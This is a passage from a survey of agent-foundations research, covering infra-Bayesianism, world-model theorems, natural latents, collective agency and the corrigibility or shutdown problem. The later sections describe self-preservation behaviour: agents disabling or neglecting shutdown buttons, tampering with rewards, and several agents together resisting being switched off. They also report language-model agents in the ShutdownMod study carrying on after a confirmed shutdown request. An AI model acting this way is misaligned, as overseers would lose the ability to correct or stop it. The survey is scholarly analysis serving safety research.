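Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, proposed an alternative in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as a mathematical framework for learning without realizability. Its hypotheses can describe only part of the environment. A hypothesis might be that every second coin toss lands heads, for instance, with no prediction about the other tosses. The agent considers every environment consistent with the hypothesis and picks the action with the best worst-case outcome. If the hypothesis is true and the agent learns it, the agent will in the long run do at least as well as anyone could guarantee from that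 fact alone, however complicated the rest of the environment is.

The simplest formal object here is a credal set, a closed set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) motivates credal sets with two urns of coloured balls. Half the balls in the first urn are red, but nobody knows the proportion in the second. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are given. A single probability can't explain this, because by symmetry the chance of red in the second urn should also be 50%. Suppose instead that an agent allows any probability of red from 30% to 70% in the second urn. A $1 bet on either colour is then worth at least 30 cents there and exactly 50 cents in the first urn, so the agent prefers the first.

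Credal sets cause trouble when the agent learns something. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins $1. If not, the agent is told so, and wins $1 if it then guesses correctly between red and black. Before the draw, its two plans compare like this:

- guess red: it wins on red or yellow, which is worth at least 33 cents (if no balls are yellow)
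- guess black: it wins on black or yellow, which is worth 67 cents whatever the mix

So the agent plans to guess black. Then it learns that the ball is not yellow. If it now ignores the yellow balls, the worst case for red is still one chance in three. The worst case for black is no chance, since all 60 of the non-red balls might have been yellow. The agent would abandon its plan and guess red.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how infra-Bayesianism prevents this. The agent attaches a number to each distribution to record the value of outcomes that its observations have ruled out. If all 60 balls had been yellow, the agent's expected winnings from yellow would have been 67 cents. It adds this amount to the value of guessing black in that case, so it keeps to its plan. An updateless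 agent that keeps a low card hidden reasons in much the same way, and Appel and Kosoy present infra-Bayesianism as a natural route to updateless decision theory.

### From definitions to algorithms

Recent work has concentrated on showing that agents can learn such hypotheses efficiently. The standard test is a version of the slot-machine problem called a robust bandit. An adversary first picks a true hypothesis, which the learner doesn't know, and each round then goes like this:

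1. The learner picks an arm.
2. The adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that arm.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and collects the reward.

The learner is compared with a player who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. If the hypothesis guarantees an average of at least 40 cents a round from one arm and 30 cents from another, the benchmark is 40 cents a round, even if the adversary lets the second arm pay 90.

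Kosoy showed in 2024 that a learner can keep its regret to about √T for a large class of these problems, but her proof did not establish that the learner could run in a reasonable time. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a special case where it can, in which the hypotheses are linear equations that connect the arm to the average outcome.

They first describe a simpler learner. It keeps a region of arms and average outcomes that it treats as possible. It plays the arm with the best worst case within that region, averages the outcomes over many rounds to reduce noise, and enlarges the region whenever the average falls outside. Its regret grows as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, this is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T, ignoring other factors. Their full algorithm runs in polynomial time and achieves √T up to logarithmic factors, which is as good as any learner can do. They also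 prove that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so we should not expect a polynomial-time learner for them.

Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses for multi-step tasks. In each situation, such a hypothesis recommends one action and sets a minimum for the sum of the immediate reward and a score for the next situation. It predicts nothing about the other actions, so it can be far simpler than the world it describes.

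Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles only simple problems in which the agent's situation never changes. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of ordinary learning agents in an environment with the kind of uncertainty that credal sets represent. In Newcomb's problem, it learned to leave the $1,000. They note that few people had previously tried to build agents based on the theory.

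David Matolcsi published "A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism" in 2023. In another essay, he objected that the theory leads naturally to a "monotonicity principle", under which an agent can never count running an extra computation as bad, even one that amounts to a mind in pain. A more general difficulty is that the theory is far from alignment. The learner in a robust bandit knows how reward depends on what happens, so the theorems cover how to get what one wants in a world one can't fully describe. A theory of alignment also has to cover learning what someone else wants. Kosoy and Pathak call their result a small step.

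### Wentworth's case for agent foundations

In a 2022 essay, "Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation", John Wentworth gave a different reason for studying agents in general. Goodhart's law makes it dangerous to give a powerful optimiser a proxy for what people want. Wentworth argued that some definitions, which he called "True Names", capture a concept so exactly that they will still match it under any amount of optimisation.

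Information theory supplies an example. Suppose an engineer wants a signal to reveal nothing about a secret number, which is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. If she requires only zero correlation between the two, a signal equal to the square of the secret passes, even though a signal of 0 reveals that the secret is 0. Mutual information, a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, is zero only if the signal is useless for guessing the secret, so it is a safe target however strongly a machine minimises it.

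Wentworth hopes to find equally robust definitions of things like agents, goals and human values. The example shows that such definitions exist for some concepts, but it gives less reason to expect one for human values, which may have no exact boundary.

In 2021, Wentworth proposed looking for these definitions by proving selection theorems. Evolution selects organisms, training selects neural networks and markets select companies. A selection theorem describes what the survivors of such a process must have in common. Yudkowsky's claim that training removes circular preferences has this form, although he did not prove it.

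One of the oldest candidates is the Good Regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. They took it to show that whatever controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows much less, namely that under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule. Conant and Ashby counted this rule as a model, even if it prescribed the same action in every state.

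### An agent that can plan must encode a world model

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proved a stronger theorem. People use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues use it for an estimate of every transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume that:

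- the environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other
- the probabilities don't change over time, and at least two actions are available
- the agent sees the whole state and doesn't act randomly
- someone can give the agent any goal made up of at most n steps, or a choice between several such goals
- its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance

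An observer who sees only which actions the agent takes for which goals can then estimate every P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A robot and a door show how the proof works. Suppose we want to know how often the robot's push opens a closed door. We give it a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a left button and then push the door ten times, with at most k openings, or it can press a right button and then push ten times, with more than k openings. If the true probability is 80%, its chances of success are:

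| | Left (at most k) | Right (more than k) |
|---|---|---|
| k = 7 | 32% | 68% |
| k = 8 | 62% | 38% |

A competent robot will press the right button when k is 7 and the left button when k is 8. From this change of button, we can infer that about eight pushes in ten succeed, without ever seeing the robot push the door. More pushes allow a more precise estimate.

For the same probability of 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle goals of 101 steps has an error of at most 0.06. With 10,001 steps, the error is at most 0.006. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, has an error of at most 0.18 at 101 steps, and this limit keeps shrinking as the goals get longer. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the first agent's error at 101 steps could be nearly five times the probability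 itself.

The result depends on the agent planning ahead. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is perfect at one-step goals but may fail at all longer ones, nobody can learn anything about the probabilities from its behaviour. Nayebi (2026) points out in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* that a thermostat can keep a room warm without a model of the room, by switching the heating on below a certain temperature.

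Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound on the error. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

### What the theorem leaves open

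The theorem supports the view that competence requires information about the world, but it doesn't show how an agent stores that information, how it reasons, or whether it uses a model to plan. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and history would also meet the theorem's conditions, and an observer could extract the probabilities from it in the same way.

Richens and colleagues hope the result will help with safety. Some safety proposals need an accurate model of the world to check an AI system's plans, and people may be unable to build one as good as the system's own. The theorem implies that they could extract the system's own model, and that the extracted model would be most accurate for systems that are good at long tasks, which are also the ones that cause most concern. But someone must first describe the states to pose the goals. This is easy in a corridor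 or a board game, but in the real world the person would need words for things that only the AI system understands, which is close to the problem of ontology identification. The theorem also takes the agent's goals as given, so it doesn't help to discover what an agent wants.

### Random choices and hidden states

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) of Dovetail extended the theorem to agents that act randomly and can't see the whole state. For random agents, δ must be below one half, because a robot in the door example that knows nothing can press a button at random and succeed half the time, whatever the true probability is. The best possible success rate is at most 1, so this robot always achieves at least half of it. Cifuentes also showed that the agent only needs to handle choices between two sequences of steps,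 which is far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) allows the agent to fail badly at some tasks as long as it does well on average. He treats each task as a bet on whether something will happen after a given series of actions. Suppose the probability that it will happen is 90%. An agent that bets on the less likely outcome a fraction w of the time wins 0.9 − 0.8w of its bets. The best possible agent wins 0.9 of them, so the relative shortfall is about 0.89w. If the shortfall is at most 5%, the agent can bet on the less likely outcome only about 6% of the time. If the probability were 55%, the same shortfall would allow such bets more than a quarter of the time. Good average performance therefore reveals what an agent knows about outcomes that are clearly likely or unlikely, but not about those with probabilities near 50%.

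The same method shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose a robot saw someone either lock or unlock a door, which now looks the same in both cases. The door has a 10% chance of opening if it was locked and a 90% chance if it was unlocked. If the robot doesn't remember which it saw, it must bet the same way in both cases on whether the door will open. Averaged over the two cases, half its bets are wrong, and it wins about 44% less than it could have. An agent that does much better must remember what it saw.

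Nayebi extends the argument to conditions that affect many tasks at once. An animal that has seen a predator should change both where it looks for food and how it gets home, even after the predator is out of sight. To do well at both, it needs a lasting internal state that tracks the danger. He compares such states to fear or alertness but makes no claim about whether an agent with them has experiences.

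His results also have limits. A single bet reveals only which outcome the agent considers more likely, so recovering the probability requires many bets at different odds. When states are hidden, different worlds can produce the same observations, and no test of behaviour can distinguish them. The recovered model also doesn't cover counterfactuals. For example, if pressing either of two buttons turns on a light half the time, a model with both probabilities predicts how often each button will work, but not whether the right button would have worked on an occasion when the left one did.

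The theorems' main limitation is that they apply only to what the tasks test. Nayebi writes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never require. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly proves that if an agent is good at a limited range of tasks, one can recover a model of only the part of the world those tasks involve. This makes the theorems more realistic, but it weakens the hope that they will describe all agents, since a language model and a bacterium succeed at very different tasks.

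### Concepts that different minds share

Nayebi also considers two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tasks and remember no more than they need. He proves that a translation exists between their memory states, although it may be very complicated.

Wentworth had long suspected that different minds would end up with many of the same concepts, because the concepts reflect how the world is organised. In *Natural Latents* (2025), he and David Lorell ask when one agent can be sure that another has a concept equivalent to one of its own. They imagine two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain it using different hidden variables, called latents.

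Suppose that a coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, and someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000. Alice explains the results by the coin's bias. The bias has two special properties:

- Mediation: for someone who knows the bias, the first batch is no further help in predicting the second.
- Redundancy: either batch alone is enough to work out the bias, with near certainty.

A variable with both properties is a natural latent. Now suppose that Bob explains the results by some other variable, M, and all we know about M is that it also mediates between the batches. If we treat redundancy as exact, we can show that M determines the bias:

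1. Given M, the two batches are independent.
2. One can calculate the bias from the first batch alone, and also from the second batch alone.
3. So given M, the bias is independent of itself.
4. Only something with a single possible value is independent of itself, so M fixes the bias.

Bob may think in terms of the metal's density or the shape of the edge, but his concept has to contain the information in Alice's. If the two properties hold only approximately, so does the result. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that both properties are necessary, so if Alice's variable lacks either one, she has no guarantee that Bob's variables determine hers. For example, if she combines the bias with the coin's colour, her variable still mediates between the batches, but nobody can work out the colour from the tosses, so Bob has no need to represent it.

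Wentworth and Lorell suggest that words tend to refer to natural latents, which would help explain how people with different ideas can communicate. They also apply the result to scientific change. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and its concept was a natural latent over those parts, then any new theory that explains how the parts are connected must contain an equivalent of that concept. This is the most direct progress so far on de Blanc's problem of what happens to a goal when an agent replaces its model. An AI system that learned nuclear physics would keep an equivalent of "diamond" if diamond is a natural latent. Someone would still have to find this equivalent inside the system, and Wentworth and Lorell call their conditions a first step.

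Alfred Harwood rejected the broader idea in a 2024 essay, "Abstractions are not Natural". The theorem itself does not settle the question, because it assumes that both agents predict the same observations equally well, and agents with different senses or goals may have no reason to do so. Two people who share every concept they need to predict what chimpanzees do may still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter. The result is therefore more promising for goals about diamonds than for goals about what is good.

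### Finding agents by changing what their actions do

To apply any of these theorems to a real system, someone first has to decide which part of it is the agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed what they called the first formal causal definition of an agent. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a mouse that runs left to reach cheese will learn to run right if someone moves the cheese. A ball rolling down a hill is not an agent under this definition, because it rolls the same way whatever is at the bottom.

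The formal model is a causal graph that pairs each ordinary variable, such as a mouse's direction or whether it gets the cheese, with a mechanism variable. The mechanism variable represents the rule that connects the ordinary variable to its causes. To test whether the mouse is an agent, an experimenter changes the rule that connects direction to cheese and checks whether the rule that chooses the direction changes in response. Kenton and colleagues turned this test into an algorithm for finding agents from data.

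Alignment researchers use causal graphs to work out what an AI system has an incentive to do, for example whether it would gain by manipulating its users. They usually assume which parts of the graph are agents, and a wrong assumption can make the safety analysis wrong.

Matt MacDermott, who co-wrote the definition, later criticised it with other colleagues in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, but the algorithm finds an agent in only one version. The method also requires someone to specify in advance which variables might be an agent's utility, and it is hard to use in practice. MacDermott and his colleagues instead measure goal-directedness in ordinary causal graphs, by how well assuming that a system pursues a certain goal predicts its behaviour.

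### Agents made of agents

Most of this work treats an agent as a single thing with a single policy, which several researchers think is the wrong place to start. In a 2020 essay on which areas of AI research matter for existential safety, Andrew Critch argued for more work on settings with many people and many AI systems. Jan Kulveit's "Hierarchical Agency: A Missing Piece in AI Alignment" (2024) objects that existing theory has no good way to describe a whole and its parts as agents at the same time, as people often do with a country and its citizens. Richard Ngo, who once doubted that rationality has a simple theory, now wants a "scale-free" one that would describe the parts of a mind, whole minds and organisations by the same principles.

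*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) formalises one of these ideas. It treats a group as an agent if one can predict the group's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal rationally. The paper uses a detailed causal model for the members and a simpler one for the group. The simpler model is valid if it correctly predicts how interventions on the members affect the group.

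In a common design for learning systems, a critic learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and an actor learns to choose the actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part aims at reward itself, and a standard analysis of the parts finds that neither has an incentive to manipulate the world. Yet the system as a whole appears to have one, which someone who checked only the parts for dangerous incentives would miss. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with a single reward-maximising agent is a valid simplification of the actor and critic.

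Their definition has to exclude trivial cases, like the twitching robot that maximises a utility function. Anything would count as an agent if its utility were constant, because every action would be equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also ask whether the supposed agent's behaviour changes when its circumstances do. They prove that, under certain conditions on the simplification, a group can't be an agent in this stronger sense if none of its members respond to anything.

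They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from some pollution by their own country but suffer from the world total. Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They compared this with a baseline that always predicts the original levels:

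| Voting method | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (citizens pay for their effect on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first two methods make a country behave much like one agent with stable preferences. When a random citizen decides, treating the country as an agent is worse than ignoring the change. So whether a group counts as an agent can depend on how its members combine their decisions, even if the members stay the same.

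Jørgensen and colleagues worry that simple AI systems might form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has individually. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks* cites the same concern as a reason to fund research on collective agency, since safeguards on each system may miss what the group does. But it criticises existing definitions of collective agency, including Jørgensen and colleagues', because they need either too many observations and experiments or simplified models that are hard to construct for real systems. Hammond, one of Jørgensen's co-authors, works at the foundation.

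Collective agency may not make the study of single agents a mistake. Richens and colleagues prove their theorem without assuming anything about what is inside an agent, so if a company or a network of AI systems met their conditions, its policy would encode a world model too, even if no member had the whole of it. The theorem can't be used to predict when a collection of systems will start to act as one agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues list a theory of this among the remaining problems.

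## 2022 to 2026: Questions about designing agents that accept correction

Researchers can also start with a property that an aligned system must have and ask how to build an agent that has it. The main example is corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. MIRI was the first to state the problem precisely, in 2015, but most later proposals came from outside MIRI, and by 2024 it had lost confidence in all technical research.

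### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI's chief executive explained the change in January 2024 in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024). She recalls that agent foundations became MIRI's focus in 2013 and that a more engineering-heavy programme replaced it in 2017. By the end of 2020, Soares thought this programme had "largely failed". Bourgon now expected policy and communications to rank above research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time. In a late 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence.

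One staff member disagreed in a footnote. They thought MIRI was better suited to research than to public campaigning, and wanted it to use its experience with agent foundations to help develop safety standards.

In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI still promised to support various technical programmes. Two months later, it announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown more pessimistic that such work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group whose money MIRI would manage. In August, Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month. By December 2025,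 MIRI had a communications team and a governance team, and supported only "a small amount" of its own alignment research (MIRI, 2025).

MIRI gave lack of time as its reason for the decision, which counts equally against slow research on design and slow research on agents in general. Soares and Yudkowsky had even come to think that people should look for ways to become more intelligent before attempting technical alignment. So MIRI's decision is poor evidence about which theoretical questions are best. The decision also did not end the research, since Demski's theorems about trust appeared after he left.

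### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagine programmers who have given an agent a utility function that may contain mistakes, and who therefore add a shutdown button. The agent takes an action, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent takes a final action. The problem is to find a utility function that meets five conditions:

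1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. Any subsystems or successors that it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues meant this as a test case and did not expect anyone to attach such buttons to real systems.

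Suppose that running on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 6. The programmers will press the button with a probability of one half, and the agent can disable it at a cost of 1:

- leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8
- disable it: 10 − 1 = 9

So the agent disables the button. The programmers could make shutdown more attractive, but too large a reward would give the agent a reason to cause the press, as the 80-tree bonus did for the tree-counter. If causing the press also lowers the outcome's value by 1, the agent has no reason to interfere as long as shutdown is worth between 8 and 12. If interfering lowered the value by only 0.1, the range would shrink to 9.8 to 10.2. A very capable agent could probably interfere with little loss, so the two outcomes would have to be worth almost exactly the same.

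A compensating payment can make the two outcomes equally valuable to the agent. The idea comes from *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which imagines a guard who holds a detonator and will destroy an AI system if it misbehaves. The system has a reason to take control of the detonator unless it is indifferent to the explosion. In the example above, a payment of 4 on shutdown makes both outcomes worth 10. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

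A fixed payment would soon be wrong. If the agent won a lottery and could now get 100 by running on, it would again want to disable the button. Soares and colleagues therefore let the payment depend on the agent's action:

payment = (expected normal utility if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody does)

A proof shows that an agent with this reward shuts down when someone presses the button and will not give up any normal utility just to change the chance of a press.

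But suppose the button is broken and repairing it would reduce the agent's utility by 0.1. If the agent does nothing, it gets 10. If it repairs the button, it gets 9.9 whether it keeps running or is shut down, because the compensation makes the two outcomes equal. So it leaves the button broken. In general, the agent will not give up any utility to keep its shutdown mechanism working, because it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. It would not make even a small effort to ensure that the machines stop on command.

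The payment also gives the agent a strange way to deal with bad luck. Suppose that someone is about to toss a coin, and the agent's normal utility will be 10 for heads and 0 for tails. It can simply watch, or it can build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button if the coin lands tails:

- watch: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- build the arm: 10

With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected utility if the button isn't pressed is 10. The utility added to compensate for a press gives the agent the same 10 after tails. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if doing so could prevent tails. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit to doing damage after any disappointing outcome, so that people would shut it down.

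Soares and colleagues thought that a better theory of counterfactuals might prevent this, because the agent treats a button press after tails as if it affected the coin. This resembles a standard criticism of evidential decision theory. The problem of a broken button seemed harder. An agent that maintained its button at any cost might spend all its resources checking it, and nobody could say how much checking would be reasonable. It was also unclear what shutting down should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping every machine at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building first would keep parts of the agent running for days. Soares and colleagues suspected that a solution might require abandoning utility maximisation.

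### Agents that are unsure of their goal

Later researchers tried other approaches. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) designs a safety layer for utility maximisers and proves results about it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes an agent that has an incentive to keep its off switch working because it is uncertain about its goal. Suppose an assistant calculates that its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20 to its user, who knows the true value. Acting at once is worth −5 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the user decide is worth 5 on average, because the user will allow the plan only if it is worth 10.

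This works because the user knows more than the assistant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025) shows that an assistant with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even when the user is perfectly rational. For instance, it may know that a plan is good, while the user, who lacks that information, would reasonably stop the plan. An uncertain agent may also resist changes to the rules by which it learns, as the 2014 agenda warned. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be eager to learn which drugs satisfy people most, but it would resist if they tried to stop it from drugging them.

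### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Elliott Thornley, who had argued that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid sure losses, proposed using such gaps to solve the shutdown problem. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument and criticises it. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He first proved a theorem about why this is difficult, which assumes that:

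- the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on what else is on offer
- it prefers a higher chance of getting the option it prefers
- it doesn't mind if probability moves between options it is indifferent between
- it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices
- it cares about the results of interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself

If such an agent prefers the outcome it expects from staying on to the one it expects from shutting down, it will reliably try to keep the shutdown button from being pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to get the button pressed.

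The theorem applies only if the agent has a preference one way or the other, and completeness is not among its assumptions. Thornley therefore wants agents that have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent prefers collecting ten coins by noon to collecting nine by noon, but has no preference between either of these and any number of coins collected by one o'clock. This lack of preference is a preferential gap, like the one between the egg and the album, rather than indifference.

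In the button example, this agent compares its options separately for each length of life. If it keeps running, it gets 10 for leaving the button alone and 9 for disabling it. Disabling the button doesn't improve any shorter life, so the agent has no reason to do it. But repairing a broken button would lower that 10 to 9.9, so the agent has no reason to do that either. Thornley's three conditions don't require repairs, and they leave out the condition about successors.

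Thornley and his colleagues have trained simple agents to behave roughly like this in small grid worlds. As Thorstad describes it, the agent earns rewards for collecting coins, but the rewards shrink if it keeps choosing runs of the same length. It does best by varying the length at random and collecting as many coins as it can each time.

Thorstad objects that solutions of this kind have a high "safety tax", meaning they make systems perform much worse. Performance could suffer, for instance, if a breakdown counts as an early end, because the agent would then have no reason to spend resources on its own maintenance. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) offers a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one without losing performance. It builds the new goal from predictions of how much reward the agent would get if it could prevent updates to its goal without giving anything up. If this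 works as intended, the agent gains nothing by preventing updates.

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as Thornley's theorem suggests. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. An agent's preferences could likewise depend on whether someone has told it to stop. This explains how an agent could obey a request. But a dog may also learn to eat where its owner can't see, and a designer would similarly have to make sure that the agent doesn't prevent people from asking it to stop.

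### Ranked safety values

Thornley gives up complete preferences, while Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives up the single reward. He proves that no single reward can satisfy the five conditions from 2015 in every environment of a certain type. In these environments, the agent can shut down and receive nothing from then on, or tamper with its reward and receive more than twice the normal maximum at every later step. An agent that adds up all its future rewards will tamper. This assumes the agent counts rewards received after the tampering. An agent like Hibbard's, which judges every change by its present goal, would have no such incentive.

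Nayebi's agent has five separate values, with weights that make safety more important than the task. The weights below are one choice that meets his conditions, if the task is worth between −1 and 1 and every irreversible action loses at least half a point for caution:

| Value | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself off | 11 |
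| Switch access | as low as −1 for changing the chance that the off switch works | 8 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Caution | as low as −1 for changing how achievable various other goals are | 5 |
| Task | usefulness to the user | 1 |

An agent that waits for approval scores 22 points more for deference than one that acts without it. Truthfulness, caution and the task together can change the total by at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points, so the agent waits, however useful the action might be. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy is always to wait for approval, keep the switch working, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects, and to do the task as well as these constraints allow.

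He also proves that an agent can meet these conditions and still do more harm than good. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes that the human overseer always refuses an action that looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is not harmful on average.

In practice, a system would have to learn the values, so Nayebi calculates what happens if it learns them imperfectly. With the weights in the table, if the learned total is never wrong by more than 0.01 and the agent's policy falls at most 0.01 short of the best one, the chance of a safety failure is at most about 13%. But the error limit has to hold in every possible situation, including ones nothing like the training data.

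The theorem for many rounds makes a much more restrictive assumption. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as an immediate one, and the margins by which the safety values outweigh the others must all exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible value). Whatever weights the designer chooses, this requires γ to be below 1/11. A reward two steps away then counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, but an agent's reasons to resist shutdown come mostly from what it could achieve later. The upper bound on the chance of failure also grows more than elevenfold with each extra round, so after a few rounds it gives almost no assurance unless the errors are extremely small.

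Nayebi meets the condition about successors by requiring every new agent to receive an exact copy of the five values. A designer could reasonably impose this rule, but it doesn't explain how an agent could judge a successor that works differently. If an attacker can rewrite the agent, no program can determine in every case whether the result will ever break the rules. This is because someone could write an agent that misbehaves only if a certain program finishes running, and no general method can predict whether a program will finish. However, Nayebi shows that checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

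Nayebi first called the framework "implementable". For example, he proposed measuring deference by the probability that a language model assigns to a signal to stop. In the February 2026 version, he writes that the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs" and presents them as a guide to what developers should try to measure.

### Several agents with working switches

All these designs are for one agent. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show that agents which are corrigible individually can become incorrigible as a group when they respond to each other strategically. The difficulty can arise even without strategy. Suppose two agents leave their own switches alone, but each takes over the other's task if the other stops. Pressing one switch then stops one agent but not the work. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists coordination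 to resist shutdown among the dangerous group abilities it wants researchers to test for.

### Cryptography as a model

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) wants to study how guarantees combine, as part of a programme to make advanced AI "safe by design". The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to do so. By 2026 it had published its plans but had not yet settled the topics of its working groups.

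RESI is modeled on the history of encryption. People long invented codes, waited for someone to break them and patched them. Modern cryptographers instead define security exactly and look for schemes that meet the definition under stated assumptions. In one standard definition, an adversary picks two messages and receives an encrypted version of one, selected at random. The scheme is secure if no efficient adversary can guess which message it was noticeably more than half the time. The definition covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which testing can't do.

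RESI plans to start on designs before it finishes the definitions. It expects some new designs to suggest the right definition, and some impossibility proofs to show that researchers should restate the problem. To explain how anyone can study systems that don't exist, RESI points to cryptographers, who studied the codes of their day but also worked out what any code could and could not achieve. Soares had used Shannon's work on chess to make a similar point. When asked whether this approach is fast enough, RESI replies that "it has to be", and adds that partial results could help with current systems in the meantime. MIRI's leaders had given up a similar hope.

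The analogy is weakest in its definitions. In the encryption game, it is clear what counts as a win for the adversary. The line between an agent that informs its programmers and one that manipulates them is less clear, and researchers disagree about the conditions an agent should meet. Thornley doesn't want an agent to cause its own shutdown, but Thorstad sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages people to shut it down when it is about to cause a catastrophe.

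### Whether design requires a theory of agency

The best argument for design questions is that proposed answers can be tested. Once Soares and colleagues had listed their conditions, anyone could show with a little arithmetic that the compensating utility term failed some of them. Developers can test existing systems too. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents a tool for checking whether a shutdown request was genuine. No model complied in every scenario, and one resisted in up to 11.7% of cases. Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine but carried on, explaining that they had work to finish.

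The 2015 results follow directly from expected utility maximisation and need no unusual ideas about agents, as *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* points out. Critics therefore go too far if they object to these results on the grounds that nobody can design a property into agents without a theory of what agents are. But the results apply only to systems that maximise expected utility, and a trained network may not have a utility function to which anyone could add a compensating term.

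Attempts to meet the conditions also raise general questions from MIRI's first agenda. The agent that presses its button after tails needs a better account of what its actions affect. An agent that builds successors of a different design needs a way to decide which to trust. Nayebi's agent can protect its switch only if its model of the world represents the switch, and someone has to find that representation, which is a case of ontology identification. When several agents work together, the designer has to decide which of them, or which group, must be correctable.

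These questions are narrower than the originals. Identifying one switch in a world-model is probably easier than finding a general way to translate every concept, and a designer who controls how successors are made may not need a general theory of trust. The work on shutdown has also clarified the goal. The broken button shows that an agent with no motive to resist correction might still fail to keep itself correctable, which one might have overlooked before 2015.

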